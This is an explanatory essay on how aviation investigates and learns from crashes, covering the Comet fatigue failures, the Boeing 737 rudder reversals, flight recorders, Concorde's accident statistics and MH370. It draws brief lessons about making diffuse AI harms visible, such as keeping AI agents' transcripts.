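# Visible and Traceable Failures: How Aviation Learns From Crashes and What That Means for AI

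## How aviation learns from a crash, and what that learning needs

Much of what engineers, regulators and investigators know about preventing aircraft accidents comes from past failures. After a crash, investigators gather the wreckage and records, work out what broke or what someone misunderstood, and recommend changes to designs, procedures or training. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators make the changes, and later flights show whether they worked. This cycle is a learning loop, in which people notice a failure, count it, trace it to its causes, fix them and check the results.

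Crashes suit the loop well because they are visible and usually attributable. People notice a crash and agree that it happened, and investigators can usually establish its causes from evidence. Many harms that people link to artificial intelligence (AI) lack one or both of these properties. For example, software that ranks thousands of patients or job applicants slightly too low does diffuse harm, spread over so many people that no single event reveals it.

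### Accidents, incidents and rates

Aviation's shared vocabulary comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The annex defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft takes damage that weakens its structure and would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. The event must occur between the time the first person boards the aircraft to fly and the time the last one leaves. An incident is a lesser event that affects safety or could do so. The industry also uses the term "near miss" for an event that caused no harm but easily could have, and airlines and regulators collect reports of these.

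A count of accidents means little without exposure, the amount of use during which they occurred. Exposure can be measured in flights or flying hours for an airliner, miles for a car, or conversations for a chatbot. The accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure. For 2024, ICAO counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights, or 2.56 per million departures, up from 66 accidents and 1.87 per million in 2023. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reported 1.13 accidents per million flights for 2024. Much of the gap arises because IATA leaves out events such as turbulence that injures a passenger without seriously damaging the aircraft. Fatal accidents are far rarer on either count. IATA recorded seven in 40.6 million flights that year, about one in every 5.8 million. These rates can be calculated because airlines log every departure,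 which makes the number of flights as reliable as the number of accidents.

### The Comet: a storm, then an unexplained loss

The British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service on 2 May 1952. The fullest record of what happened to it is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so the difference in pressure between its cabin and the outside air was about 50 per cent greater than usual. Each flight pressurised the cabin and then released the pressure. Repeated loading can break metal that would withstand a much larger steady load, a weakness engineers call fatigue.

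British and international rules required a cabin to be tested at one and a third times its working pressure, but de Havilland tested the Comet's cabin at twice its working pressure. Its engineers and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on whether British airliners were fit to fly, believed that a cabin undamaged by that test would not fail from fatigue in service. When thinking about fatigue in pressure cabins began to change in 1952 and 1953, de Havilland pressurised the front section of its test cabin about 16,000 more times. The skin eventually cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so it concluded that the cabin had an ample safety margin.

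By then one Comet had broken up in the air. On 2 May 1953, G-ALYV left Calcutta in a violent thunderstorm and came apart six minutes later, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court of inquiry reported on 26 May that the structure had failed through overstress, caused by either severe gusts or the pilot over-controlling the aircraft. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that the court also asked for a closer study of the wreckage to find the part that failed first.

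The storm may well have been the cause. Lord Cohen's court reviewed the crash again with the fatigue evidence and saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian inquiry's finding, and the official cause has never changed. The FAA nevertheless treats the Calcutta crash as the first in a series of three and writes as though a short fatigue life had affected that aircraft too, which neither inquiry established. Although the crash was visible to everyone, nobody suspected the cabin at the time, because the storm was a plausible explanation and there was no pressing reason to look further.

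The next loss came with no such explanation. On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP, flying from Rome to London in good weather, was climbing through about 27,000 feet when a radio message from its crew broke off mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea off the island of Elba and all 35 people on board died. The operator, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet passenger services at once. A committee under Charles Abell, a senior BOAC engineer, listed possible causes, including vibration of the control surfaces, faults in the flying controls, fatigue of the wing, weak window panels and an engine fire. The committee thought fire was the most likely. De Havilland's designers still believed the repeated pressure tests had removed any doubt about fatigue in the cabin.

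BOAC and de Havilland then modified the aircraft to guard against each item on the list. Lord Brabazon, chairman of the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The chairman of the Air Safety Board, an advisory body, however, wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba loss. He thought a severe gust would completely account for Calcutta, but that some other cause, common to both disasters, remained possible. He still saw no justification for restricting the Comet. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March 1954, when the salvage ships had raised only part of the wreck and people expected to recover much less of it than they eventually did.

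Sixteen days later, on 8 April, the Comet G-ALYY broke up near Naples on a flight from Rome to Cairo, killing 21 people. It had been in the air for about as long as the Elba aircraft and was at a similar stage of its climb. BOAC stopped flying Comets again, and within days the minister withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness. The modifications made that spring had been extensive and careful, but none of them addressed the part that was failing.

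### The tank and the wreckage

The minister of supply then gave the problem to Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough. The two crashes had happened in similar conditions, and the modifications made since the Elba crash seemed to rule out many of the other possible causes. On 18 April Hall decided to test a complete cabin by pressurising it repeatedly.

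His engineers put G-ALYU, a Comet that had already flown in service, in a tank built for the test and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin to raise the pressure to that of a flight, then released it, while machinery bent the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because it compresses so little that a failing cabin merely splits. With air inside, the failure would have been equivalent to a 500-pound bomb exploding and would have destroyed the evidence of where it began. The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights before the test, and the cabin gave way at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 1,830 more. Algae in the water had discoloured the crack, which showed that it had been open for several pressure cycles before the cabin failed.

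The aircraft tested in the tank lasted 3,060 flights, a third of its planned life but more than twice as many as either lost aircraft. The one off Elba had made 1,290 flights and the one near Naples 900. Percy Walker, head of structures at Farnborough, was not surprised by the spread. Nominally identical structures under high stress can differ by at least nine to one in the number of loadings they survive, and these three differed by a little over three to one. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, argued that the tank test showed only that fatigue was possible, and that eliminating every other cause was the only way to show it was probable. The court adopted his reasoning and concluded that every other cause had been eliminated.

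Much of that confidence came from wreckage recovered from the sea bed. Naval vessels searched in water 70 to 100 fathoms deep with television cameras, which nobody had used for such a purpose before, and by the end of August 1954 they had raised about 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft by weight. At Farnborough, staff took wooden models designed to break where they suspected the real aircraft had broken, dropped them from a balloon, and compared how the pieces fell with how the wreckage had struck the sea. They concluded that parts of the cabin top might have fallen further back along the flight path, so trawlers searched there. An Italian fishing boat brought up the decisive piece of cabin skin. Cabin paint smeared on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wing was still whole and the aircraft was flying more or less normally.

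The Naples wreck lay too deep to be recovered and studied as the Elba wreck was. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, reports in *HC Deb 16 February 1955 vol 537 cc388-92* (1955) that the minister told the House of Commons the court could give no positive answer on the cause of the Naples accident. The Farnborough investigators had said only that their explanation for Elba appeared to apply to Naples too, so the explanation for Naples rested on the thorough tracing of the Elba crash.

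### Were square windows to blame?

The inquiry's evidence supports only part of the popular story, in which the Comet's square passenger windows cracked at the corners and designers have made aircraft windows round ever since. In the tank test, the failure did begin at the corner of a cabin window, which was also an escape hatch. On the Elba aircraft, however, the first fracture ran through one of two windows in the cabin roof that covered the aerials of a radio navigation aid. Investigators found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near one corner of that window. Lord Cohen thought the fracture probably started at that hole but would not call it certain, because a small crack from the aircraft's manufacture lay near the opposite corner.

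He found that the fundamental cause was stress in the skin around the corners of windows and other openings. It was too high for a long life, and any small irregularity could raise it further. De Havilland had calculated about 28,000 pounds per square inch, averaged over two or three inches of skin near a corner. Measurements on the tank aircraft indicated about 43,000 at the edge, in a metal that breaks at about 65,000. The two figures describe different things, as the assessors pointed out, but the higher one mattered for fatigue. The FAA blames the "squarish" shape in particular, and stress does concentrate at abrupt corners. But Alfred Murphy, a University of Birmingham metallurgist who testified, gave priority to lowering the general level of stress so that the structure could tolerate the small flaws that manufacture always leaves.

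It was still unclear why de Havilland's own test section had survived 16,000 cycles when a real aircraft failed after about 3,000. The company had earlier loaded the section to twice the working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points, which reduced the stress there in every later cycle. The company had therefore unwittingly strengthened the section before testing its endurance. Lord Cohen called this a partial explanation and said that no direct proof was possible. The FAA gives it as the main reason and calls using one cabin for both tests the significant misstep.

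The fixes addressed the cause that the investigation had found. De Havilland undertook to reduce the general stress in the cabin and the local peaks, and to repair a crack only if the repaired part would be as strong and last as long as one that had never cracked. The court recommended tests on complete cabins and much wider use of strain gauges, which measure stress on the actual structure. In July 1956 a revised British rule required a fatigue test on a complete pressure cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. The Comet returned to airline service four years after its grounding, as the redesigned Comet 4. Government researchers kept testing old Comets. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes further tests on one of several Comet fuselages set aside for research and compares the results with the earlier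 experiments.

### Keeping investigation apart from blame

The government asked Lord Cohen's court to find the cause of the accident and to say whether anyone's default or negligence had brought it about. The court concluded that none had. De Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice, and the court judged its reliance on the static test reasonable given what was known at the time.

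Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators may still pursue the people responsible, but only in separate proceedings. The annex also restricts the release of some evidence, such as witness statements and cockpit recordings, for purposes other than the investigation. These rules exist because a mechanic or pilot who expects to be prosecuted over what investigators learn has reason to tell them less.

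The Comet inquiry suggests that separation helps but may not be strictly necessary. De Havilland attended with lawyers and at first disagreed sharply with Farnborough over the calculations, but it eventually accepted the conclusions. It also repaired the test aircraft after the first failure so that Farnborough could continue its experiments. It is impossible to know how freely the company would have cooperated if the court had been inclined to find negligence. The rule also does not remove blame in practice. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, notes that American accident reports conventionally apportion blame, and gives as an example the finding that an airline's maintenance programme was deficient after part of a Boeing 737's cabin roof tore away over Hawaii in 1988.

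### Accidents that teach and accidents that do not

The sociologist John Downer uses that accident, to Aloha Airlines Flight 243, as the main case in his argument about which failures people can learn from. An older line of research, begun by the British sociologist Barry Turner in the 1970s, treats disasters as failures of foresight, in which someone should have acted on the warnings. The American sociologist Charles Perrow departed from this view in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short web commentary, sets out his two conditions for normal accidents. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in intricate ways, and tight coupling when trouble in one part spreads easily to others. In a system with both, small faults will eventually combine into a catastrophe. Perrow's leading example is the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979,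 where a blocked filter, closed valves, a hidden warning light and a stuck relief valve coincided. Such a coincidence is unlikely to recur, so studying it changes little in what engineers believe.

Downer adds the epistemic accident, his term for one that happens because a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false. Boeing had divided the 737's skin into small panels so that a crack would open a harmless flap and let the pressure out. On Flight 243, an eighteen-foot length of cabin came off instead. Such an accident is likely to happen again because every aircraft built on the same belief has the same weakness, so there is a great deal to learn from it. Downer expects these accidents to be most common in highly innovative designs.

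The Comet fits his description closely. The belief that a cabin was safe from fatigue if it had survived double pressure was widely shared and reasonable, but it was wrong, and it applied to every Comet in the fleet. In hindsight, the crack at the window corner in 1953 was an unheeded warning, as someone of Turner's persuasion could point out, but the engineers who saw it took it as the expected end of a test that had already run far longer than they needed.

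### Why tests are not enough

Downer later built this into a general argument about very reliable machines. Regulators ask airliner designers to show that a catastrophic failure of a critical system will occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. One test system running day and night would take about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, and a hundred would take more than a thousand years. Nobody can run such a test, so engineers test the parts, make assumptions about how they behave together, and calculate the failure rate of the whole system.

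The calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions. Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors, because tests and models have inherent limits. A test must resemble real use in every respect that matters, but engineers cannot be certain beforehand which respects matter. De Havilland's test specimen, unlike a production cabin, had once been over-pressurised, which seemed to show that it was strong.

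Jet airliners nonetheless reach levels of reliability that, on this argument, no test could have established. Downer attributes this to the industry's accumulated service experience, the record of how designs have performed in actual use. The industry also practises design stability, keeping each new aircraft close to the last so that old lessons still apply, and it studies its failures closely. On this account, formal proof of safety in advance matters less than regulators and manufacturers suggest.

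The arithmetic in this argument is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is more open. Navigation, pilot training, weather forecasting and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Downer also reviews the work of scholars who study what they call high reliability organisations, and who look for the source of safety in how these organisations run their daily operations. Service experience and stable designs could be necessary for safety without fully explaining it.

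### What Concorde's clean record was worth

A simple piece of statistics shows how much service experience it takes. Suppose that each flight of some aircraft has the same small probability *p* of ending in a crash. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a crash is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, and one can reject that value of *p*. The largest value that survives satisfies

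(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If there are no crashes in *n* flights, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the crash rate is below about 3/*n*. By the same rule, ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion hours with this confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, three times as long as the billion-hour test.

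Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 and had no fatal crash until July 2000. In total, British Airways and Air France made fewer than 100,000 flights with it. Even 100,000 flights without a fatal crash would show only that the crash rate was probably below 30 per million flights. IATA's 2024 figures put the rate of fatal accidents across all airliners at about 0.17 per million. Concorde's record was therefore consistent both with a crash rate equal to that average and with one more than 150 times higher. At about 4,000 flights a year, Concorde would have needed more than 4,000 years without a fatal crash to show that its rate was probably no higher than today's average. A fleet of 5,000 short-haul jets, each making four flights a day, would need less than two and a half years.

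Then one Concorde crashed outside Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground, and the estimated crash rate went from zero to at least ten per million flights. That estimate was nearly as uncertain as the earlier estimate of zero, because one crash in 100,000 flights is consistent with true rates from about 0.3 to 56 per million.

The Comet's defect, by contrast, destroyed aircraft so often that it showed up even in a tiny fleet. By April 1954 the type had flown almost 25,000 hours, or some 8,000 flights at about three hours each, and three aircraft had broken up in the air. Even if the storm alone destroyed the Calcutta aircraft, two losses in so few flights was too high a rate to miss. A flaw that destroyed one aircraft every ten million flights would have gone unnoticed for as long as the Comet flew.

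Downer has doubts about nuclear reactors for the same reason, since regulators also demand extreme reliability from them in advance. The world's airliners make about 40 million flights a year and, at two hours each, accumulate a billion flying hours in a little over twelve years. Some 440 power reactors running continuously would need about 260 years to accumulate as many operating hours. Reactors also differ more from one another than airliners do, so lessons from one apply less well to others, and the public will not accept a series of meltdowns as a way to learn. Downer concludes that aviation's methods transfer to other fields much less readily than people suppose, and that its success is a poor reason to trust assurances about machines that lack its operating experience.

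### Who gets hurt, and how soon

Exposure cannot be the whole explanation, though, because ships also make many voyages, and sinkings and collisions are hard to overlook. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow asked why airlines had become so much safer than merchant shipping. He pointed to who is harmed and when. Airline passengers include politicians, executives and other influential people, and a crash kills them at once and in public, and the victims are named. Passengers can also avoid an airline they distrust, and pilots have strong unions. The people who die on cargo ships are mostly poorly organised seamen of low status. Spilled oil and chemicals harm other people, who are scattered, largely anonymous and often affected only later. Shipowners could insure their losses and keep operating.

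A lost ship is as obvious as a lost aircraft, but a failure that its victims can see may not affect anyone with the power to order an investigation. Shipping and aviation differ in many other ways, including the age of the vessels, the number of countries that register them and the pressure on captains to keep a schedule, so the difference in who the victims are cannot be the full explanation.

### Two explanations to test

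The Comet's history can be used to argue that people learn from failures only when those failures are visible and attributable. The crashes near Calcutta and Elba were both visible. But after Calcutta, investigators asked the wrong question, or at least an incomplete one, and after Elba, the cause was still unknown when the aircraft went back into service with its fault uncorrected. The cabin was fixed only after engineers traced the failure to a particular kind of crack. If the claim is right, the outlook for diffuse harms from AI is poor, because people would not start learning from them until a catastrophe occurred.

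A rival view holds that institutions make failures visible. Nobody could see the fatigue crack in the Elba aircraft while it lay on the sea floor. It became evidence because a navy searched for the wreckage, a laboratory had a tank built, and a court made the parties explain themselves in public. Institutions also decide in advance how much evidence a failure will leave. The Comets carried no flight recorder, the crash-protected device that stores flight data or cockpit sound, but airliners today must carry one. Similarly, the developer of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line, can choose whether to keep the transcript, the record of its reasoning, messages and actions. On this view, a harm that leaves no wreckage stays hidden mainly because nobody has the duty, money and authority to look for it, and a reporting rule or a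 careful statistical comparison might reveal it before anybody dies.

The Comet case cannot settle the matter, because the failure was spectacular and the government was also prepared to spend heavily on explaining it. The order of events gives the strong claim some support. Ships began searching for the Elba wreck within weeks, but the government gave Farnborough the whole problem only after the Naples crash, which brought the deaths to 56 in three months.

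## The Boeing 737 rudder: what flight recorders can and cannot show

Investigators had to reconstruct the Comet's last moments from wreckage because no Comet carried a recorder. The losses led David Warren, a chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, to wonder what a cockpit recorder might have preserved. He had seen a pocket-sized sound recorder at a trade fair, and in 1954 he proposed putting something similar in airliners. His prototype, finished a few years later, stored up to four hours of speech and instrument readings on steel wire. Australian officials showed little interest until 1960, when an airliner crashed into the sea off Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The inquiry could not find the cause, and Australia then became the first country to require cockpit voice recorders.

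US regulators required flight data recorders before they required cockpit voice recorders. From 1958, large airliners that flew above 25,000 feet had to carry a recorder whose needles scratched traces of altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration onto a strip of metal foil.

Airliners now carry both a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours in solid-state memory. On aircraft built since August 2002, US rules require it to store at least 88 quantities, including the positions of the pilots' controls and of the surfaces they move. The voice recorder continually records over its oldest sound. In the 1990s it typically kept the last 30 minutes. Later aircraft keep two hours, and European rules now require 25 hours on large new airliners. As with an AI agent's transcript, someone has to choose what to store, and on an aircraft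 does so years before the accident the recording may help explain. In the 1990s, the choice of what to store contributed to a years-long dispute over two Boeing 737 crashes.

### United 585: an exhaustive search and no cause

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585 was approaching Colorado Springs when it swung and rolled to the right, then dived into the ground. This took about ten seconds and killed all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account of this crash and the two events that followed it in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999).

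The aircraft's data recorder stored five parameters: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and whether a pilot was pressing the radio's transmit button. It did not even store the bank angle, so investigators had to work it out indirectly.

Weather was one possible cause. Strong winds over mountains can create a rotor, a rolling tube of air. Simulations showed that a rotor would have to turn at about 0.6 radians (34 degrees) per second to make a 737 extremely hard to control. Meteorologists estimated that a typical rotor that day turned at a tenth of that rate. The recorded data also did not fit an encounter with a strong rotor.

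The other suspected cause was the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right. Twice in the week before the crash, pilots had reported that it moved without their command. Mechanics had replaced parts of the yaw damper, a device that automatically moves the rudder slightly to stop the aircraft swaying.

The rudder pedals in a Boeing 737 operate a hydraulic power control unit, in which a valve directs high-pressure fluid to push the rudder one way or the other. Inside the valve, a rod called the primary slide moves within a sleeve called the secondary slide, which moves within a fixed housing. A light command moves only the rod, and a stronger one also moves the sleeve. The designers expected that if one slide jammed, the other could still control the rudder.

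In July 1992, a ground check on another United 737 revealed a flaw in this arrangement. If the rod jammed to the sleeve and pushed it to its internal stop, the rudder in some units could move opposite to the pilot's command. Investigators measured the valve from Flight 585 and found that its dimensions ruled this out. They were right to suspect that the valve had reversed the rudder, but they knew of only one way that could happen.

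In December 1992 the NTSB reported that it "could not identify conclusive evidence to explain the loss". It named a control malfunction and a severe atmospheric disturbance as the two most likely explanations but did not choose between them. The Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Report* (1993), which relayed the result to the industry, described the investigation as exhaustive.

### USAir 427: thirteen quantities, but no rudder

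On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a 737-300, was approaching Pittsburgh in clear, smooth air when it yawed and rolled left and fell about 5,000 feet, killing all 132 people on board. The impact broke up the aircraft so thoroughly that searchers used ground-penetrating radar and dug some pieces out from eight feet down.

This recorder stored 13 quantities, including bank angle, pitch and the position of the control column. It did not store the position of the rudder or the pedals, and the rules did not require it to. Although the 737-300 dated from the 1980s, regulators classed it with the original 737 of the 1960s. For designs certified before October 1969, the rules required only 11 quantities, and not until May 1995. Newer designs needed 17. Downer credits much of aviation's safety to design stability, which carries lessons from older aircraft into newer ones, but here it also carried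 over an old exemption. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, made a similar complaint about the rudder system itself. It argued in its submission to the NTSB, available in AVweb's *USAir 427*, that the system had met 1967 standards but did not meet the current ones.

The most important measurement missing from the recorders was the rudder's position. Investigators had to estimate it by using a computer model to find rudder movements that would reproduce the recorded headings and bank angles. The pedal position would have been almost as valuable. If the pedal and rudder had both gone left, investigators would have suspected the pilots, but if the pilots had pressed the right pedal and the rudder had still gone left, the valve would have been to blame.

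Investigators also considered whether another plane's wake had caused the crash. A Boeing 727 had passed the same spot 69 seconds earlier, and its wake had probably drifted into Flight 427's path. In the autumn of 1995 the NTSB had test pilots fly a 737 through the smoke-marked wake of a 727 about 150 times. The wake could roll the aircraft sharply, but the effects usually lasted only a few seconds and never led to a loss of control. Pilots with airline experience called the encounters routine. The wake could therefore have caused the first jolt but not the dive.

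A rudder held hard over could explain the crash of Flight 427. Below a 737's crossover airspeed, even full use of the roll controls cannot overcome a rudder that has moved as far as the airflow allows. In its submission, also on AVweb, US Airways argued that Flight 427 was at or below this speed and that Boeing had never told airlines about the limit.

### Eastwind 517: a crew that could describe it

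Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, a 737-200 with 53 people on board, was descending towards Richmond, Virginia, on 9 June 1996 when the captain felt a kick on the right rudder pedal. The aircraft then yawed and rolled to the right. He told investigators that he pressed the left pedal and "stood pretty hard" on it, but it felt stiffer than usual and the rudder did not respond normally. He also turned the wheel against the roll and added power on the right engine. The crew switched off the yaw damper as part of their emergency checklist, and a few seconds later the trouble stopped, with nobody hurt. The aircraft was flying at about 250 knots, so its roll controls were far more powerful than they would have been on a slow final approach.

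| Flight | Outcome | Quantities stored | Bank angle | Rudder or pedal position | Cockpit voice recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United 585, March 1991 | 25 killed | 5 | No | No | Survived |
| USAir 427, September 1994 | 132 killed | 13 | Yes | No | Survived, excellent quality |
| Eastwind 517, June 1996 | No injuries | 11 | Yes | No | Overwritten before landing or soon after |

The captain described how the pedal felt, which no recorder had stored. His testimony also contained errors, which the recorder helped to expose. He first estimated that the aircraft had banked 25 to 30 degrees, but the data showed 10 to 15. Five days after the event he thought he had pushed the pedal three or four inches, but two years later he said no more than one or two.

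Mechanics had set the Eastwind aircraft's yaw damper off centre, so it could push the rudder 4.5 degrees to the right instead of the normal 3. Chafed wiring could have caused a short circuit and a full yaw damper command. These defects could explain at least part of the upset without a rudder reversal, so the incident was weaker evidence about the two crashes than the captain's account alone would suggest.

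### The thermal test

The NTSB had meanwhile been testing the power control unit from Flight 427, which had survived the crash well enough to run. One early idea was that a piece of debris had jammed the unit's valve. When engineers put chips of various materials into a similar valve, nearly all sheared under less force than the controls could apply. The hardest chips left visible marks on the metal.

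In January 1996 the NTSB set up a panel of outside experts to review this work. The panel's recommendations led to tests that August and October of how temperature affected the valve. Engineers cooled the accident unit and a new one to between −27 and −40°F, roughly the temperatures they then expected inside the tail, and pumped warmer hydraulic fluid through them. Both units worked normally when the engineers simulated normal flight and then an overheating hydraulic pump.

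In a harsher test, the engineers let each unit cool to about −40°F with no fluid circulating, then injected fluid at 170°F directly into it. This produced a difference of up to 180°F (100°C) between the fluid and the valve housing. The new unit still worked, but on the accident unit the input crank stuck in the full left rudder position for about five seconds at the end of the fourth command. In a later run, moving the crank back took about 124 pounds of force, when it normally took less than 5. The gap between the sleeve and the housing in that valve was only 0.00013 inches, about three thousandths of a millimetre, so the sleeve could seize if it warmed and expanded faster than the housing.

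Brief surges in the measured fluid flow when the valve stuck suggested that the rudder actuator had reversed, though nobody present saw it happen. Boeing's engineers studied the data and modified a new unit to hold its sleeve jammed at chosen positions. When the sleeve was stuck more than halfway from neutral and they applied a full command, the linkage inside the unit flexed. This let the rod travel past its intended stop and open the wrong passages, so the fluid drove the rudder the opposite way. A pilot who pressed hard on the pedal to correct a swing could therefore make it worse.

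After the tests, engineers took the accident valve apart and found no marks from the jamming. It also passed the manufacturer's standard acceptance test. A valve could evidently jam, free itself and look undamaged afterwards, so even a careful inspection of the wreckage might find no sign of a jam.

### What Boeing disputed

Boeing accepted that the rudder had swung to its limit and that a jammed valve could reverse it, but disputed that a reversal had happened on Flight 427. It argued that the pilots might have pressed the left pedal after the wake startled them. In its own review of the evidence, which the FAA (2022) has posted, Boeing listed possible failures of the rudder system and possible actions by the crew, and considered which could qualify as a probable cause.

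The thermal test left Boeing room for doubt. Later in 1996 Boeing measured temperatures on a 737 in flight for the NTSB. At 35,000 feet the valve housing was at 35°F and the incoming fluid at 22 to 34°F, a difference of at most 13°F. In Boeing's own tests the following February, a valve with the tightest clearances the factory allowed jammed only when the difference reached 145°F. The thermal test had shown that the valve could jam, but under conditions that nobody had found in normal flight. Walter Tye had made much the same objection to the Comet tank test.

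The pilot explanation had problems too. One of the pilots would have had to hold down the wrong pedal while the nose swung in the direction he was pushing it. Three outside specialists studied the pilots' speech and breathing on the voice recording for signs of physical effort, because the recorder held no direct evidence of what their feet were doing. All the parties also had a stake in the outcome, since Boeing's explanation would have protected its design and those of the airline and the union would have protected the crew.

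In March 1999 the NTSB decided against Boeing. It stated without qualification that the aircraft had gone out of control because the rudder moved to its limit, but said only that the rudder had "most likely" moved against the pilots' command because the sleeve had jammed and the rod had travelled too far.

On 27 March 2001, ten years after the Colorado Springs crash, the NTSB adopted a new report on the accident. *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision with Terrain* (2001) now named a rudder reversal as the most likely cause. Its findings, reproduced in an online accident record headed *United Airlines*, held that a mountain rotor was very unlikely to have been responsible. Field measurements near Colorado Springs in 1997 had recorded no rotor turning faster than 0.05 radians per second. The winds aloft on the day of the crash had been two to three times stronger than during those measurements,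 but even three times that rotation rate was only a quarter of what the simulations required.

The five quantities recorded in 1991 had not changed by 2001, but investigators could interpret them differently because they now knew of a second way for the valve to fail and had two similar events for comparison. The NTSB said in its announcement that the decision reflected what it had learned from both crashes and the non-fatal incident. Investigators' ability to explain a failure can therefore change long after the event, provided that somebody keeps the evidence. The three explanations are not fully independent, however, because the board's simulations of all three flights used Boeing's aerodynamic models. A serious error in those models could have distorted all three.

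### Fixes that came before the answer

Before it had settled on a cause, the NTSB sent the FAA 22 recommendations, in October 1996 and February 1997, on the rudder system and on recovering an aircraft from an upset. The FAA ordered new crew procedures for a jammed rudder more than two years before the NTSB's final report in 1999. Boeing redesigned the valve, and by June 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001), it had refitted the power control units on every 737 flown in the United States. The 1999 report had already recorded fractures in the sleeves of some redesigned valves. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install a new rudder control system within six years.

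The recorders took longer to improve, although missing data had added years to both crash investigations. In February 1995 the NTSB asked the FAA to require recorders that stored more quantities, and marked one of its three recommendations urgent. When the Eastwind aircraft rolled over Virginia more than 15 months later, its recorder still stored only 11 quantities, which did not include rudder position. The FAA issued a new rule in July 1997, about two and a half years after the request. It gave airlines until August 2001 to add control positions to older aircraft, and required aircraft built from August 2002 to record 88 quantities.

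Accident counts alone would have been a poor guide to the fault. *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reported that more than 3,000 of the aircraft were in use and that Boeing estimated one took off every six seconds. That makes about five million flights a year. Two Comet losses in about 8,000 flights were impossible to miss, but two 737 losses three and a half years apart barely affected the accident rate, so someone had to notice that the two crashes resembled each other.

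In *Why System Safety Professionals Should Read Accident Reports*, C. Michael Holloway of NASA and Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow include both crashes among accidents in which people understood the potential consequences but not the likelihood. They suggest that designers put more effort into eliminating severe hazards or limiting their consequences, and less into making them even rarer. The advice suits this case, but their classification understates how much was unknown. Before October 1996, nobody could have estimated the likelihood of this particular reversal because nobody knew that the linkage could flex enough to cause it, so the crashes are closer to Downer's epistemic accidents.

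The case partly supports and partly undercuts the strong claim that people learn only from visible and attributable failures. The Colorado Springs crash was visible to everyone, but between 1991 and 1994 no fix addressed the jam that the NTSB later blamed, and 132 more people died in the Pittsburgh crash. After Pittsburgh, though, engineers and regulators changed procedures and began redesigning parts while the cause was still in dispute. They could do this because the NTSB had kept the old file and the damaged components, and had the money for years of tests. It is less clear how much the third event, Eastwind 517, contributed. The outside panel that prompted the thermal tests had begun work five months earlier, so the decisive experiment may well have happened without the Eastwind event.

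### MH370: a loss without a recorder

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board and disappeared from radar. The only electronic evidence of its later position is a series of roughly hourly signals to a satellite, which ended about seven hours after take-off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ocean Infinity Launches New Search for Lost Flight MH370* (2025). Each signal gives the aircraft's distance from the satellite but not its exact location, so the search area is vast. Investigators have confirmed that three wing fragments that washed ashore came from the aircraft, according to The Rakyat Post's *12 Years Since MH370 Disappeared, Here's The Search Update So Far* (2026). The official 2018 report concluded that someone had probably manipulated the controls deliberately but could not determine who.

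The marine robotics company Ocean Infinity searched about 7,571 square kilometres of a new 15,000-square-kilometre area between March 2025 and January 2026 without finding the wreck of MH370. Malaysia has extended the contract to 30 June 2027 and will pay $70 million only if the company succeeds. Kenh14's *Công nghệ nào đang được dùng để tìm máy bay MH370?* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, reported that as of 13 November 2026 neither side had announced when the ships would return, although the minister expected them between November and April.

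Even if the voice recorder were recovered, it might not include the turn off course, because it kept only the last two hours of sound and the aircraft flew on for several hours after turning. The data recorder, if readable, should hold the whole flight. Without either recorder, regulators could still act on the one failure they understood, that a large airliner could go missing for hours. Since 2018 ICAO standards have required airlines to track large aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes.

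## Warnings before a crash: confidential reports and the 2025 Washington collision

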